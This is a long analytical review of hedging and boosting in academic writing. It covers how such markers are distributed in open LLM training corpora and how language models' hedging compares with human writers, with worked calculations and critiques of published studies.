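| Education | 14.4 | 12.5 | 8.8 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| History | 13.3 | 11.4 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| Mechanical engineering | 12.7 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.3 |
| Physics | 11.8 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 8.4 |

Hedges fell by 37% to 40% in every field, but at different times. Most of the decline came before 1990 in physics and engineering, and after 1990 in education and history. The gap between soft and hard fields therefore widened and then narrowed. On average, the two soft fields had about 13% more hedges than the two hard ones in 1960, 47% more in 1990 and 16% more in 2020.

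If this pattern is general, the large gap in Hyland's articles, collected by about 2001, may partly reflect when they were written. I would not conclude that the gap has closed, because Takimoto's articles, from shortly before 2015, still have a ratio of 1.6. Takimoto also looked at different soft fields, and education and history may have moved closer to the sciences than philosophy or marketing has.

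Findings from other studies are more consistent for soft fields than for hard ones. Yang and Guo cite work by Hyland and Jiang on articles from 1965 to 2015, which found that hedges and boosters declined in applied linguistics and sociology but generally increased in biology and electrical engineering. A study of doctoral dissertations also found that hedges declined in the humanities and increased in the sciences. But a study of biochemistry articles from 1972 to 2017 found that hedges declined and boosters increased. The direction of change in the hard sciences therefore seems to depend on the discipline, the kind of text or the word list, and it isn't clear which matters most.

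Individual words changed more sharply than the totals. The combined rate of "may" and "would" fell by 57% in physics, while "suggest", "assume" and "indicate" became slightly more common across the four fields. "Probably" dropped out of the 15 most common softening words in education and history. None of the 1960 physics articles used "around" to round numbers, but by 2020 it was the most common word for doing so. These changes could help show which period's habits a model has picked up, although 20 articles per field and year is a small sample for any single word.

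Promotional language, by contrast, has become more common. Hyland and Jiang, in *'Our striking results demonstrate …'*, searched 360 articles from 1965, 1990 and 2015 for about 400 words that can promote research, and counted only the promotional uses. The rate rose from 13.0 to 15.5 per 1,000 words, an increase of 19%. Almost all of the growth came from biology and electrical engineering, which had caught up with applied linguistics by 2015.

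This is consistent with the decline in boosters, because Hyland and Jiang counted boosters together with words of praise. The most common items in 2015 included "important", "new" and "significant", and an author can call a finding important without claiming to be sure of it. Studies of whether scientists, or models, have become more certain need to count boosters and words of praise separately.

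### Which differences could reveal imitation

The contrast in hedging between the discussion and methods sections of medical and biological articles is the best candidate for a test of imitation. Three researchers found it independently, and in Varttala's medical articles the ratio was 2.3. It also occurs within single articles, so differences between authors, journals or decades can't explain it. A model that had learned the conventions of medical articles should reproduce the contrast, so hedging evenly across sections would show that it had missed one of them. But discussions contain more speculative claims, so a model that hedged only according to its confidence might show some of the same pattern. A strict test must therefore keep the claim the same while changing the section.

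The gap between soft and hard fields is the next best-supported difference. Soft fields hedged more in Hyland's, Takimoto's and Yang and Guo's articles, but the size of the gap ranged from 13% to about 70%. Anyone testing a model should therefore predict that it will hedge more in philosophy than in engineering, without treating 1.7 as the correct ratio.

Boosters are a poor test across disciplines because the ranking of disciplines by booster use reverses between studies. Popular science is promising because the differences in medicine and technology are large, but the evidence for them comes mainly from one study that didn't match topics. There is still too little evidence on languages to predict the size of any difference. Trends in the hard sciences are so inconsistent that we can't predict even their direction.

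Absolute rates are the least reliable basis for judging a model's hedging. A model that produced 18 hedges per 1,000 words in a mechanical engineering article would look far too cautious beside Hyland's figure of 8.2 but about right beside Takimoto's 17.6. Only a count that applies the same hedge list and the same checks to human and model text can show whether the model is too cautious.

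## How to find these norms in a model's training text

A model can imitate the hedging of medical articles only if its training text included medical articles. Some developers publish their whole training corpus, so anyone can check what it contains. A researcher can label the documents by source, count the markers in each source, and weight each source's rate by its share of the training tokens. This shows roughly how often a word such as "may" appeared in pretraining, and in what kind of text.

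The Allen Institute for AI, which develops the OLMo models, built its first open corpus partly for research on how training text relates to the models trained on it (*Dolma*, 2024). The corpus includes web pages, academic papers, code, Wikipedia and public-domain books.

### How much of the text is science

*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes an early open corpus of the same name, made from 22 sources. Measured in bytes, 14.4% of it came from PubMed Central, an archive of full biomedical articles, 9.0% from the preprint server arXiv and 3.1% from PubMed abstracts. Small collections of philosophy papers and grant abstracts brought the scientific total to 27%.

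That share fell as corpora grew to trillions of tokens and developers filled them mainly with web pages. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a corpus of about 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% of it from the web. The main collection of academic papers has 58.6 billion tokens, or 1.5% of the corpus, which also includes some arXiv papers. For the next model, the developers replaced that collection with a much larger one of academic PDFs. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the PDFs supply 805 billion of the 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens and arXiv papers another 51 billion, for a combined 14.4%.

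Corpora from 2026 also differ in how many academic papers they include and from which fields. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that academic papers make up 16.69% of the planned first stage of pretraining and 5.94% of the last. Their overall share stays near 16% because the first stage is much longer than the rest. This category also includes a few legal documents and patents. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a corpus of about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of it web data, in which the only labelled papers come from arXiv. Papers on arXiv are mostly in mathematics, computer science and physics, while those in PubMed Central are biomedical. Physicists hedged less than biologists in Hyland's articles, so models trained on two corpora with the same share of science could still learn different amounts of hedging.

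Each source's share has to be calculated from the text the model trained on, not from the pool that text was drawn from, because developers repeat some sources and use only part of others. The Olmo 3 pool contains 21 billion tokens of arXiv papers, but the final mix contains 51 billion because the papers were repeated.

A bigger problem is that "web pages", the largest label in most of these corpora, covers many genres, including news stories, forum threads and theses. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduces classifiers that sort pages by topic and by kind, with 24 categories for each. The kinds include academic writing, news articles, comment sections and question-and-answer forums. The classifiers are small models trained to imitate a large language model's labels on a sample of pages. On pages whose kind the large model labelled with fairly high confidence, the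 small model agreed with it 91.8% of the time overall and 80.5% of the time in its worst category.

The Olmo 3 developers sorted their web text only by topic, so a researcher who wanted to compare hedging in its news stories and forum threads would first have to run the other classifier. For their own experiments, the developers made a sample of about 150 billion tokens with nearly the same proportions. A sample of that size would be ample for common markers, so the researcher would not need to classify all 5.93 trillion tokens.

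Quality filters can also change the mix of genres unintentionally. Wettig and colleagues found that one popular filter, which keeps pages that seem educational, favours genres similar to those in a mix they had tuned for an exam-style benchmark. That mix gave extra weight to academic writing and question-and-answer forums. Filtering for quality may therefore increase the number of hedges in the corpus.

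### A worked weighting

The best rates to use would come from the training corpus itself, but rates from the Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA), a billion-word collection divided by genre, can serve as an illustration. *Frequency of Spoken and Written Modal Verbs Used by ESL/ EFL Students* (Al-Jabbawi and Majeed, 2024) reports 181,799 uses of "may" in COCA's academic section, 94,871 in newspapers and 84,022 in speech. Dividing by the size of each section gives 1,503, 772 and 660 uses per million words.

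Suppose that Olmo 3's scientific text uses "may" at the academic rate and everything else uses it at the newspaper rate. A million words of training text would then contain 144,000 words of science with about 216 uses of "may", and 856,000 other words with about 661. Science would supply 216 of 877 uses, or 25%. The same calculation for the older corpora gives very different results:

| Corpus | Scientific share of the text | Estimated share of all uses of "may" |
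|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 27% | 42% |
| OLMo 2 (main paper collection only) | 1.5% | 3% |
| Olmo 3 | 14.4% | 25% |

The estimate for Olmo 3 doesn't depend much on using newspapers to represent the other text. Using the rate for speech instead raises it to 28%. Scientific papers would supply half of the uses of "may" only if they contained it about six times as often as the other text, and in COCA they contain it only about twice as often as newspapers. So most uses of "may" in this model's training text probably came from outside labelled scientific papers.

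There are several sources of error. Al-Jabbawi and Majeed describe a plain search for each verb, so their counts include uses of "may" that are not hedges. The rates are per word and the shares are in tokens, but this makes little difference for ordinary prose, because the OLMo 2 figures imply 1.15 tokens per word for academic papers and 1.12 for web pages. The "science" label is also imperfect, since the PDFs surely include documents other than research papers, and the web pages include some research papers.

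A useful count reports the hedging rate for each genre as well as the weighted total, because each genre's influence on the model depends on the prompt. When a model continues a discussion section, the discussion sections in its training text matter far more than the corpus average. The average probably matters most when a prompt gives few clues about genre. Even if exactly 25% of the hedges in the corpus came from science, science would not necessarily account for a quarter of the hedges the model writes.

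The analysis should separate papers into sections where possible, because the contrast between discussion and methods is the best candidate for testing imitation. Some corpora make this easy by keeping section headings. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) keeps them for its PubMed Central articles, although the model it describes classifies text rather than writing it.

### Hedges in answers, boosters in questions

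Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) published the first count of this kind in a pretraining corpus in *Navigating the Grey Area*. They had found that models answered trivia questions less accurately when the prompt contained a booster, and they looked for an explanation in the Pile. They counted five hedging phrases and seven boosting ones in the Pile's Stack Exchange section, which comes from a network of question-and-answer sites and makes up 5% of the corpus.

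Hedges were about twice as common in answers as in questions, at 436 and 222 per million words. Boosters were less common in answers, at 104 compared with 280 in questions. People giving answers therefore sounded less certain than people asking for help.

But separating the most common phrase of each type from the rest shows that only half of this result is solid:

| Uses per million words | Questions | Answers |
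|---|---|---|
| "I think" | 162.2 | 302.7 |
| The other hedges | 60.1 | 133.5 |
| "I know" | 245.2 | 69.0 |
| The other boosters | 34.4 | 34.7 |

The pattern for boosters disappears completely when "I know" is excluded, while the pattern for hedges holds without "I think". Zhou and colleagues give "it must be" as an example of a booster typical of questions, but it is nearly twice as common in answers. "I know" is also a doubtful booster in a question. Someone who writes "I know how to open the file, but it comes out empty" is not claiming to know the answer, and a simple search for "I know" would also match "how do I know whether it worked?"

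Zhou and colleagues also read 100 samples for two of the phrases to see how people used them. In questions, people used "I'm sure" 34 times to admit ignorance or show that they belonged to the group, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". In answers, they used "I think" 25 times to give an instruction or correction politely, as in "I think you meant to write". These uses have little to do with doubt, and a model trained on them would learn to say "I think" when correcting people.

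Percentages can mislead in the same way. On these sites, "100%" was more often part of a hedge than a claim of complete certainty. Zhou and colleagues sampled 100 instances, half from questions and half from answers, after removing uses in computer code. In 44 it appeared with a negation, and half of those expressed uncertainty, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Only 3 expressed complete certainty.

They also found that some percentages are far more common than others across the Pile, with peaks at multiples of 5 and 10, and especially at 50%, 95% and 100%. They suggest that phrases like "95% confidence interval" may contribute. A model that gives its confidence as 95% could therefore be repeating a common number, although the counts alone can't show that it is.

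### Comparing four genres

Ulmer and colleagues extended this kind of count to 10,000 news articles, 1,000 arXiv papers, 50,000 Reddit comments and 500 books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books. They gathered markers from earlier studies, used chatbots to help add more, and had a linguist check the list. A program counted the markers, then subtracted negated forms and markers that were part of another, such as "certain" in "almost certain".

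The most common markers differed by genre, and so did the percentages. News articles used "100" exceptionally often, which Ulmer and colleagues attribute to quotations from people who say they are absolutely certain. Books and Reddit comments used "50" much more often than arXiv papers did. Of the whole-number percentages, 79% never appeared in the books.

This is good evidence that genres differ in the words they use for certainty, but weaker evidence about how certain they sound. The list of strengtheners (the paper's term for boosters) includes "will", "should", "evidence" and even "likely", which many researchers count as a hedge. The sentence "the shop will open on Monday" in a news story would therefore add one to the total. The results also describe how often markers occur relative to each other, not per 1,000 words, so they can't be used in a weighting like the one above.

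The choice of texts also limits what we can infer about models from the counts. The texts include no ordinary web pages, the main component of most of the open corpora above, and cover science only through arXiv. Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge that they had no access to the training data of the commercial models they studied, or to its breakdown by genre, so they used public collections that the models may never have been trained on. They made a separate count for the example answers used in post-training.

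### When a model can read only the abstract

Open corpora don't contain a representative sample of scientific papers. The crawler that collected PDFs for Olmo 3 does not bypass paywalls, and *ModernELECTRA* uses only papers that are open for reuse. The abstract of a paywalled paper is usually free to read, so the training text may include the abstract but not the article.

The Pile included many biomedical papers only as abstracts. Its PubMed Central articles were mostly recent, while its PubMed abstracts went back to 1946. The sizes that Gao and colleagues give imply about 3 million full articles and 15.5 million abstracts, so at least 12 million papers appeared only as abstracts. The full articles still supplied nearly five times as much text because they are much longer.

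A model trained only on abstracts could learn to express too much certainty if authors state their results more firmly there than in the rest of the paper. Suppose an abstract says that a drug "lowered blood pressure", while the discussion says it "may have lowered blood pressure, although the patients also changed their diet". A model that saw only the abstract would not learn about the change in diet.

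In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Mike Thelwall of the University of Sheffield tested whether abstracts do make stronger claims. He gave GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the full text of articles from eight journals of the open-access publisher MDPI. He asked the model to name each article's main result, then rate from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed it in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. After he dropped articles without all three ratings, about 14,100 remained.

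The discussion was more cautious than the abstract and conclusion in six journals, which covered agronomy, electronics, mathematics, healthcare, chemistry and sustainability. In the humanities and social science journals, the ratings were similar across sections. The strongest claims were in the abstract in some journals and in the conclusion in others.

This fits Varttala's counts, in which the discussion sections of medical articles had far more hedges than the abstracts. The abstracts had nearly as many hedges as the articles as a whole, but they seem to lack the caution that authors attach to the main result when they discuss it at length.

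Thelwall did not compare the ratings with human ones because the question was how a language model would read the text. That is reasonable, but the model was given the whole article and rated all three sections in one answer, so its ratings of the discussions may reflect how cautious discussions usually are. A stricter test would present each passage separately, without saying which section it came from. MDPI's articles are also free to read, and the results may differ for paywalled journals, where a model's training text may include only the abstracts.

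More importantly, the study did not test whether any model gives overconfident answers as a result. That would require comparing models trained on abstracts with models trained on full texts, or at least comparing one model's answers about papers that were in its training text in full with its answers about papers that were not. The effect might be smaller than the ratings suggest. A model can learn from open-access articles how cautious discussion sections usually are, and apply that habit to a paper that was in its training text only as an abstract. It could then put a "may" in the right place, but would still lack the particular reason for doubt.

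### What outsiders can't know about closed models

*OLMo* (2024) notes that developers often keep pretraining data private even when they release the model. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists every dataset in a corpus of about 27 trillion tokens and how often each was repeated, and contrasts this with the common practice of disclosing only the total token count.

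The total size of a corpus is useless for this purpose, because science supplied anywhere from 3% to 42% of all uses of "may" in the estimates above, depending on its share of the corpus. A list of percentages, such as the one for A.X K2, is more helpful because researchers can combine it with rates from other sources to make an estimate. But they need the text itself to count the markers, check them by hand and find out which sections of papers they came from.

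Open corpora may also be a poor guide to what closed models were trained on. Thelwall cites a 2024 report in *Nature* that publishers are selling papers to AI developers. A company that bought these papers could train on the full text of articles that Olmo 3's crawler had to leave out, so the worry about abstracts would apply less to its models. Outsiders usually can't tell which papers a company bought, how often it repeated them in training or what its filters removed.

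## How to compare a model's hedging with that of human writers

Outsiders often can't see a closed model's training data, but they can count the hedges in its output and compare them with those in human writing. Such comparisons have so far given conflicting results. Jiang and Hyland (2026), in *Taking a stance*, found almost three times as many hedges per 1,000 words in British students' essays as in ChatGPT's. Pham (2026), in *Metadiscourse in ChatGPT-generated and human-written research articles in linguistics*, found two thirds more hedges in ChatGPT's articles than in those by human linguists. Both results could be right because the genres differ, but the studies also used different prompts and counting methods.

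### What has to match

The human and model texts should belong to the same genre, cover the same topics and be about the same length. The humans and the model should also have been given the same task and information. If the humans report an experiment they ran and the model invents one, only the humans have real results to be unsure about.

Length matters even for rates per 1,000 words, because short texts often divide their words among sections differently from long ones. In the medical articles Varttala studied, the discussion made up 29% of the words, and the average for the whole article was 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words. If a model matched the human rates both in the discussion and in the rest of the article, but made the discussion half of the article, its average would be 25.9, and it would look more cautious than the human writers.

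The human texts should date from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, because later texts may come partly from models. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which a detector classified 21% of the 75,000 peer reviews for a 2026 machine learning conference as model-written, although the conference prohibited this. Including such texts in the human group would make people and models look more alike than they are. But older texts may be in the models' training data, so researchers should also check that a model isn't reproducing them.

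It's best to test several models, since one company's assistant may have habits that others lack, and to include base models where possible. Base models only continue text, so a researcher can give a base model and its assistant version the title and opening paragraphs of the same human article, then compare both continuations with what the author wrote. This keeps genre, topic and length nearly constant. None of the studies in this section includes a base model, so they can't show whether a difference from human writers began in pretraining or post-training.

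The prompt shouldn't tell the model how sure to sound unless the human writers had the same instruction. This is easy to get wrong, because ordinary requests such as "write persuasively" or "be balanced" already affect hedging.

### Fewer hedges in essays and chats

Jiang and Hyland compared 145 essays by GPT-4, a model from 2023, with 145 by British students on the same topics, including transport, boxing and fox hunting. The essays were similar in length, at about 500 words for the model and 540 for the students. Jiang and Hyland searched for Hyland's stance markers, checked every hit by hand, and agreed on 96% of a sample that both coded. The table shows their counts for some common hedges, converted to rates per 1,000 words.

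| Hedge | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|
| would | 0.25 | 7.67 |
| could | 1.52 | 2.88 |
| may | 1.30 | 2.51 |
| often | 1.72 | 0.63 |
| perhaps | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| probably | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| All hedges | 7.46 | 21.25 |

"Would" accounts for more than half of the gap between the students' hedging and GPT-4's. Without it, the students hedged about 1.9 times as often as GPT-4, instead of 2.8 times. Many uses of "would" may have little to do with doubt. For example, one student uses it to describe the consequence of a proposal, writing that many people would lose their jobs "if boxing were to be banned".

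The topics may also have raised the students' count, because some of the policies they discussed were still undecided when they wrote. One student argues that the United Kingdom should ban fox hunting. By the time GPT-4 appeared, fox hunting had been illegal in England and Wales for 18 years, and Britain had left the European Union, another of the topics. Two essays on the same topic can therefore address different questions if they were written decades apart.

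Which hedges a model uses is as informative as how many it uses. GPT-4's most common hedge was "often", which limits how frequently something happens, and it hardly ever wrote "perhaps" or "probably". It seems to have qualified its claims mostly by narrowing them, and much less by indicating they might be false.

The students also used more boosters than the model, at 9.9 per 1,000 words compared with 3.1. Hyland's list includes "think" and "believe" as boosters, although Zhou and colleagues treated "I think" as a hedge. These two verbs account for 142 of the students' 771 boosters and 6 of the model's 222. Without them the rates are 8.1 and 3.0, so the students used more boosters however the two verbs are classified.

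GPT-4 used fewer hedges and fewer boosters than the students, and it referred to itself only 6 times, compared with 250 times for the students. Its style is more impersonal, and calling it simply more confident would be misleading.

The prompt may have contributed, since it described GPT-4 as "an expert in academic writing" and called for "a persuasive writing style". Students are also an odd comparison for a model prompted to write as an expert. Jiang and Hyland note that these students used stance markers more often than research article authors do, possibly from inexperience. But GPT-4 used them less often than those authors too, so the choice of students can't explain the whole difference.

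The significance test also overstates how certain the result is, because it treats every word as separate evidence. The sample prompt asked for 16 essays at once, so the 145 model essays probably come from only about ten requests, and essays written in one reply may share phrasing. The difference in hedging is large enough that it would probably remain significant under a stricter test, but smaller differences between individual words might not.

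An earlier study, Jiang and Hyland's *Rhetorical distinctions* (2025), also found fewer hedges and boosters in ChatGPT's argumentative essays than in British students', though this adds little independent evidence if the two studies' essays overlap. Pham cites a 2025 study by Mo and Crosthwaite in which human essays again contained more hedges and boosters.

Liu and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction in their persuasion experiment. People used hedges roughly 40% more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3, two models from 2024. The task was well matched because the human and model persuaders argued for assigned answers to mostly the same questions. Both also knew the correct answers to the trivia questions, so people can't have hedged on those simply because they didn't know the answer. The assigned answer was wrong in about half of the cases, and some people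 may have hedged because they were uncomfortable lying.

But the prompt told the models to persuade without ever giving disclaimers or apologies, and to keep their messages concise. They might have hedged more without these instructions.

Claude's lower rate of hedging doesn't seem to explain why it was more persuasive than people, because how much persuaders hedged did not predict whether quiz takers followed their advice. The use of "maximizers" such as "absolutely" and "totally" did predict it, and Claude used more of them than people did. In the statistical model, maximizers accounted for about 1.5 percentage points of Claude's roughly 8-point advantage. That analysis was exploratory, though, and DeepSeek used even more maximizers than Claude but was less persuasive.

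### When the prompt asks for doubt

Bakhshi's prompt had the opposite bias. Each model received a question based on a human expert's essay, with instructions to write about 1,500 words, take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty". The human authors had no such instructions.

The design is otherwise better than most. The human texts all predate November 2022 and include 75 by experts, from outlets such as *Aeon* and *The New Yorker*, and 75 by non-experts, mostly from *Medium* and *Real Life*. The 75 model texts come from GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are much newer than the models in the other comparisons of hedge rates.

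The main results separate markers tied to evidence from performed hesitancy, such as the unexplained remark that a question is "deeply nuanced":

| Measure | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-tied markers per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Performed hesitancy per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Texts that end with the question open | 3% | 8% | 24% |

Counting both kinds of marker, experts use 0.34 per sentence and models use 0.36, so they differ mainly in which kind they use. These totals are not hedging rates, because the evidence-tied group includes boosters such as "clearly" and "certainly". A language model labelled the markers, without a formal check against human coders.

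Performed hesitancy has two forms, and the averages suggest that the models' excess is larger in one than in the other. Phrases about complexity appeared 7.3 times per model text and 4.6 times per expert text, which accounts for less than half of the gap. The rest comes from remarks such as "It depends on how one defines causation". A writer told to acknowledge a counterargument and engage with uncertainty might add such remarks. The writer could also easily comply by leaving the question open at the end.

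Bakhshi argues that the instruction probably reduced performed hesitancy, so the true excess could be larger. But the instruction could just as well have increased performed hesitancy, because a model with no specific evidence to discuss can most easily satisfy a request for uncertainty with general remarks about complexity. Running the same questions without the instruction would show which effect it had.

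The four models didn't differ significantly on the study's combined measures. This fits the idea that assistants from different companies share a style. But the study had only 12 to 31 texts per model, so it could easily have missed real differences.

### More hedges in research articles

Pham compared 100 articles from two linguistics journals with 100 that ChatGPT wrote on the same topics. ChatGPT's articles had 3.4 hedges per 1,000 words, and the human ones had 2.1. The booster rates were almost equal, at 0.96 and 0.90.

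This appears to contradict the essay studies, but the human rate is too low to be credible. Hyland's rate for applied linguistics was 18.0, nearly nine times as high. Conventions have changed, but not by that much, so the count probably missed most hedges. ChatGPT could then seem to hedge more just because it favored the few words that were counted.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The human articles date from 2020 to 2024, so models may have helped write some of them. Pham asked ChatGPT for 5,000 words, but its articles average about 2,300, compared with 7,300 for the human ones. If the shorter articles gave more of their space to conclusions and recommendations, that would raise their hedging rate. The examples of ChatGPT's hedging include a sentence that begins "Future research might explore more disciplines" and another that recommends explicit teaching, both typical of the end of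 an article.

ChatGPT also had no data to report. It made up the findings in "the findings suggest", so the phrase could only follow convention. These articles are therefore evidence of the conventions the model has learned for linguistics articles, but not of whether it would hedge real results more or less than a linguist would.

### Neutral essays and lost hedges

A model can also make a text less committed without adding any hedges. Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini as they liked. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among those who let the model write much of the text than among those who wrote without a model.

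An essay can be neutral without hedging. One that says "money clearly helps the poor and clearly does nothing for the rich" takes no side but has two boosters and no hedges. Participants also chose how heavily to use the model. Those without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write, and would have produced neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 participants in one group with the 45 in the other would avoid this problem, because they were assigned at random.

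Abdulhai and colleagues made a fairer comparison in their second experiment. They used essays on self-driving cars that 86 students had written in 2021 and revised after receiving an expert's feedback, and gave the same drafts and feedback to three models. When asked for a general revision, the models reduced the number of pronouns by 40% to 60%, while the students typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%. A text with so few pronouns can't use phrases like "I think" or "we believe" very often, which would help explain the impersonal style of ChatGPT's essays.

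They report emotional words and parts of speech but no hedging rates. In one of their examples, a student wrote that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars", and Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" when asked to correct the grammar. But the prompt also included an expert's feedback, which could include advice on content. Without feedback, the grammar prompt changed the essays' meaning only about a third as much, by a measure that represents each text as a list of numbers. The student essays are public, so counting the hedges before and after revision would be easy.

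### Do models level out the differences between genres?

A comparison within one genre can't answer this, even if everything matches. A model's average can look perfectly human while it ignores the difference between genres, as this made-up example shows:

| Hedges per 1,000 words | Discussion | Methods | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 30 | 15 | 2.0 |
| Model A | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Model B | 24 | 21 | 1.1 |

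If the two sections are equally long, model B has the same average as the human authors, 22.5, but its hedging barely differs between the sections. Model A hedges a third less than people do but preserves the difference between sections. Comparing only averages would make model B look more human, although model A has learned the convention better.

The published counts can't yet show which of these cases real models resemble, because the answer depends on which human count one uses. In the essay and article studies taken together, people's rates differ about tenfold between the two genres (21.3 and 2.1) and ChatGPT's only about twofold (7.5 and 3.4), which would suggest strong levelling. If Hyland's 18.0 for applied linguistics replaces the doubtful 2.1, people's rates hardly differ and ChatGPT's vary more.

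A better study would have the same models write in several genres and count the hedges in all the model and human texts in the same way. Comparing the ratio of hedging rates between sections, instead of the rates themselves, reduces the error from an imperfect list of hedges. If a list catches only 60% of the hedges in both discussion and methods sections, the rates will be too low but the ratio between them will still be correct. The ratio will be wrong if the list catches a larger share in one section than in the other, so researchers still need to check samples by hand.

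## How to trace a model's hedges to its training text

One way to connect a model's hedges to its training text is to check whether the hedges common in that text are also common in the model's answers. A match would not prove where the model learned them, because a model could hedge exactly like a medical journal after learning to do so from other text. Another way is to estimate which training documents made a particular answer more likely. The strongest evidence would come from changing the training text and seeing whether the hedging changes too, but few studies have done anything like this.

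### Comparing frequencies

Ulmer and colleagues compared public text collections with models' answers to 100 questions from each of several exam subjects. They put the questions to six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The study used Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, to compare how common each marker was in the collections and in the answers. A pair of markers agrees if the same marker ranks higher in both lists. Tau is the number of pairs that agree minus the number that disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

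Suppose the order in a corpus, from most to least common, is "may", "could", "likely", "perhaps", and the order in a model's answers is "could", "likely", "may", "perhaps". Four of the six pairs of words are in the same order in both lists, and two are reversed ("may" with "could" and "may" with "likely"). Tau is therefore (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33.

Ulmer and colleagues found correlations from 0.33 to 0.53 for markers. If ties are ignored, this means 67% to 77% of pairs were in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Further checks, including one on percentages, gave weaker correlations, from 0.06 to 0.47.

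Models that had learned their markers from such text would produce a correlation like this, but so would any competent writer of English, because "may" is more common than "conceivably" in almost every kind of text. A novelist's hedge frequencies would probably correlate positively with Reddit's even if the novelist had never read a Reddit comment.

Comparing genres would be a better test. If a model's physics answers matched the ranking of hedges in arXiv papers more closely than the ranking in Reddit comments, and its casual answers matched the Reddit ranking more closely, the English common to both genres could not explain the difference. Even then, the correlation would not identify which documents the model learned from.

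### Tracing an answer to documents

Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to find the documents behind a model's stated confidence. Their method, TracVC, requires access to the training text, so they applied it mainly to the open OLMo models. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a question, then gives the probability that its answer is correct, as a number between 0 and 1.
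2. A search engine finds the ten training examples whose words best match the question and answer (the content-related examples). It also finds the ten that best match the request for a probability and the number the model gave (the confidence-related examples).
3. A calculation estimates how much each example influenced the model.
4. Every content-related example is paired with every confidence-related one, and the researchers count how often each type has the higher influence.

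If the content-related examples usually have more influence than the confidence-related ones, the model's confidence may be based on text about the topic. If they usually have less, the model may be copying how people talk about confidence, whatever the topic.

The influence estimate uses gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers that shows how a small change to each of the model's internal values would change its prediction error on a text. If two texts have gradients that point in similar directions, training on one should also make the model better at predicting the other. With D as the gradient for the training document and T as the gradient for the test exchange, the score is their cosine similarity:

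influence = (D · T) / (‖D‖ × ‖T‖)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by the magnitudes of the lists, so a document doesn't score highly just because its gradient is large.

Real gradients contain millions of numbers, but this example uses two. If the test exchange has the gradient (3, 4), a document with the gradient (4, 3) scores (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96, so training on it would help the model predict the exchange. A document with the gradient (4, −3) scores (12 − 12) / (5 × 5), or 0, so training on it would make no difference. Actual scores are much lower than 0.96. When the question was who escaped from Alcatraz, the top documents for the two smaller OLMo models scored just over 0.2. The top post-training example for OLMo2-13B was unrelated to the question and scored 0.029.

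The final measure is the number of pairs that content-related examples win, divided by the number that confidence-related examples win. Here is a made-up case with three examples of each type:

| Content-related example | Against 0.10 | Against 0.05 | Against 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | wins | wins | wins |
| 0.06 | loses | wins | wins |
| 0.03 | loses | loses | wins |

The content-related examples win six comparisons and lose three, so the ratio is 2. With ten examples of each type there are 100 comparisons per question, and Xia and colleagues add up the wins and losses for all 4,817 questions before dividing. These are their results, with the combined ratio also converted to a percentage:

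| Model | Pretraining text | Post-training text | Both | Comparisons won by content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |

Xia and colleagues suggest that OLMo2-13B may imitate expressions of certainty without grounding them in content, perhaps because larger models are more sensitive to superficial patterns. But the percentages show only a modest tendency, and one 13B model can't establish an effect of size. The result also depends on how one summarises the scores, since content-related examples had the higher average influence for OLMo2-13B too.

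### What the tracing can't show

TracVC traces numbers, so it provides no direct evidence about hedging words such as "may" or "suggests". It isn't clear that it explains the numbers either. The test gradient covers the question, the answer and the request for a probability as well as the probability. When Xia and colleagues left the probability out, the combined ratios barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.75 for OLMo2-13B and from 1.42 to 1.41 for OLMo2-7B. A measure that changes so little without the stated confidence can't reveal much about why a model gave 0.9 and not 0.6, although Xia and colleagues take the small change as a sign that the method is robust.

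The confidence-related examples also vary less than the questions do, because the request for a probability is always the same and the search changes only when the model gives a different number. If a model answers 0.9 a thousand times, the same ten documents should represent "confidence" each time, so a few unusual documents could shift the whole ratio.

Both stages favour shared words. The search engine ranks documents by word overlap, so it can miss one that makes the same point in different terms. The second stage compares gradients of the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. A token that doesn't occur in a text has no gradient there, so only tokens in both texts can add to the similarity. A document full of the word "probability" therefore has an advantage, whether or not the model learned anything about confidence from it.

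Gradient similarity also only approximates the effect of retraining the model without the document. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates sometimes predict the results of retraining poorly, so they report totals and don't interpret individual scores.

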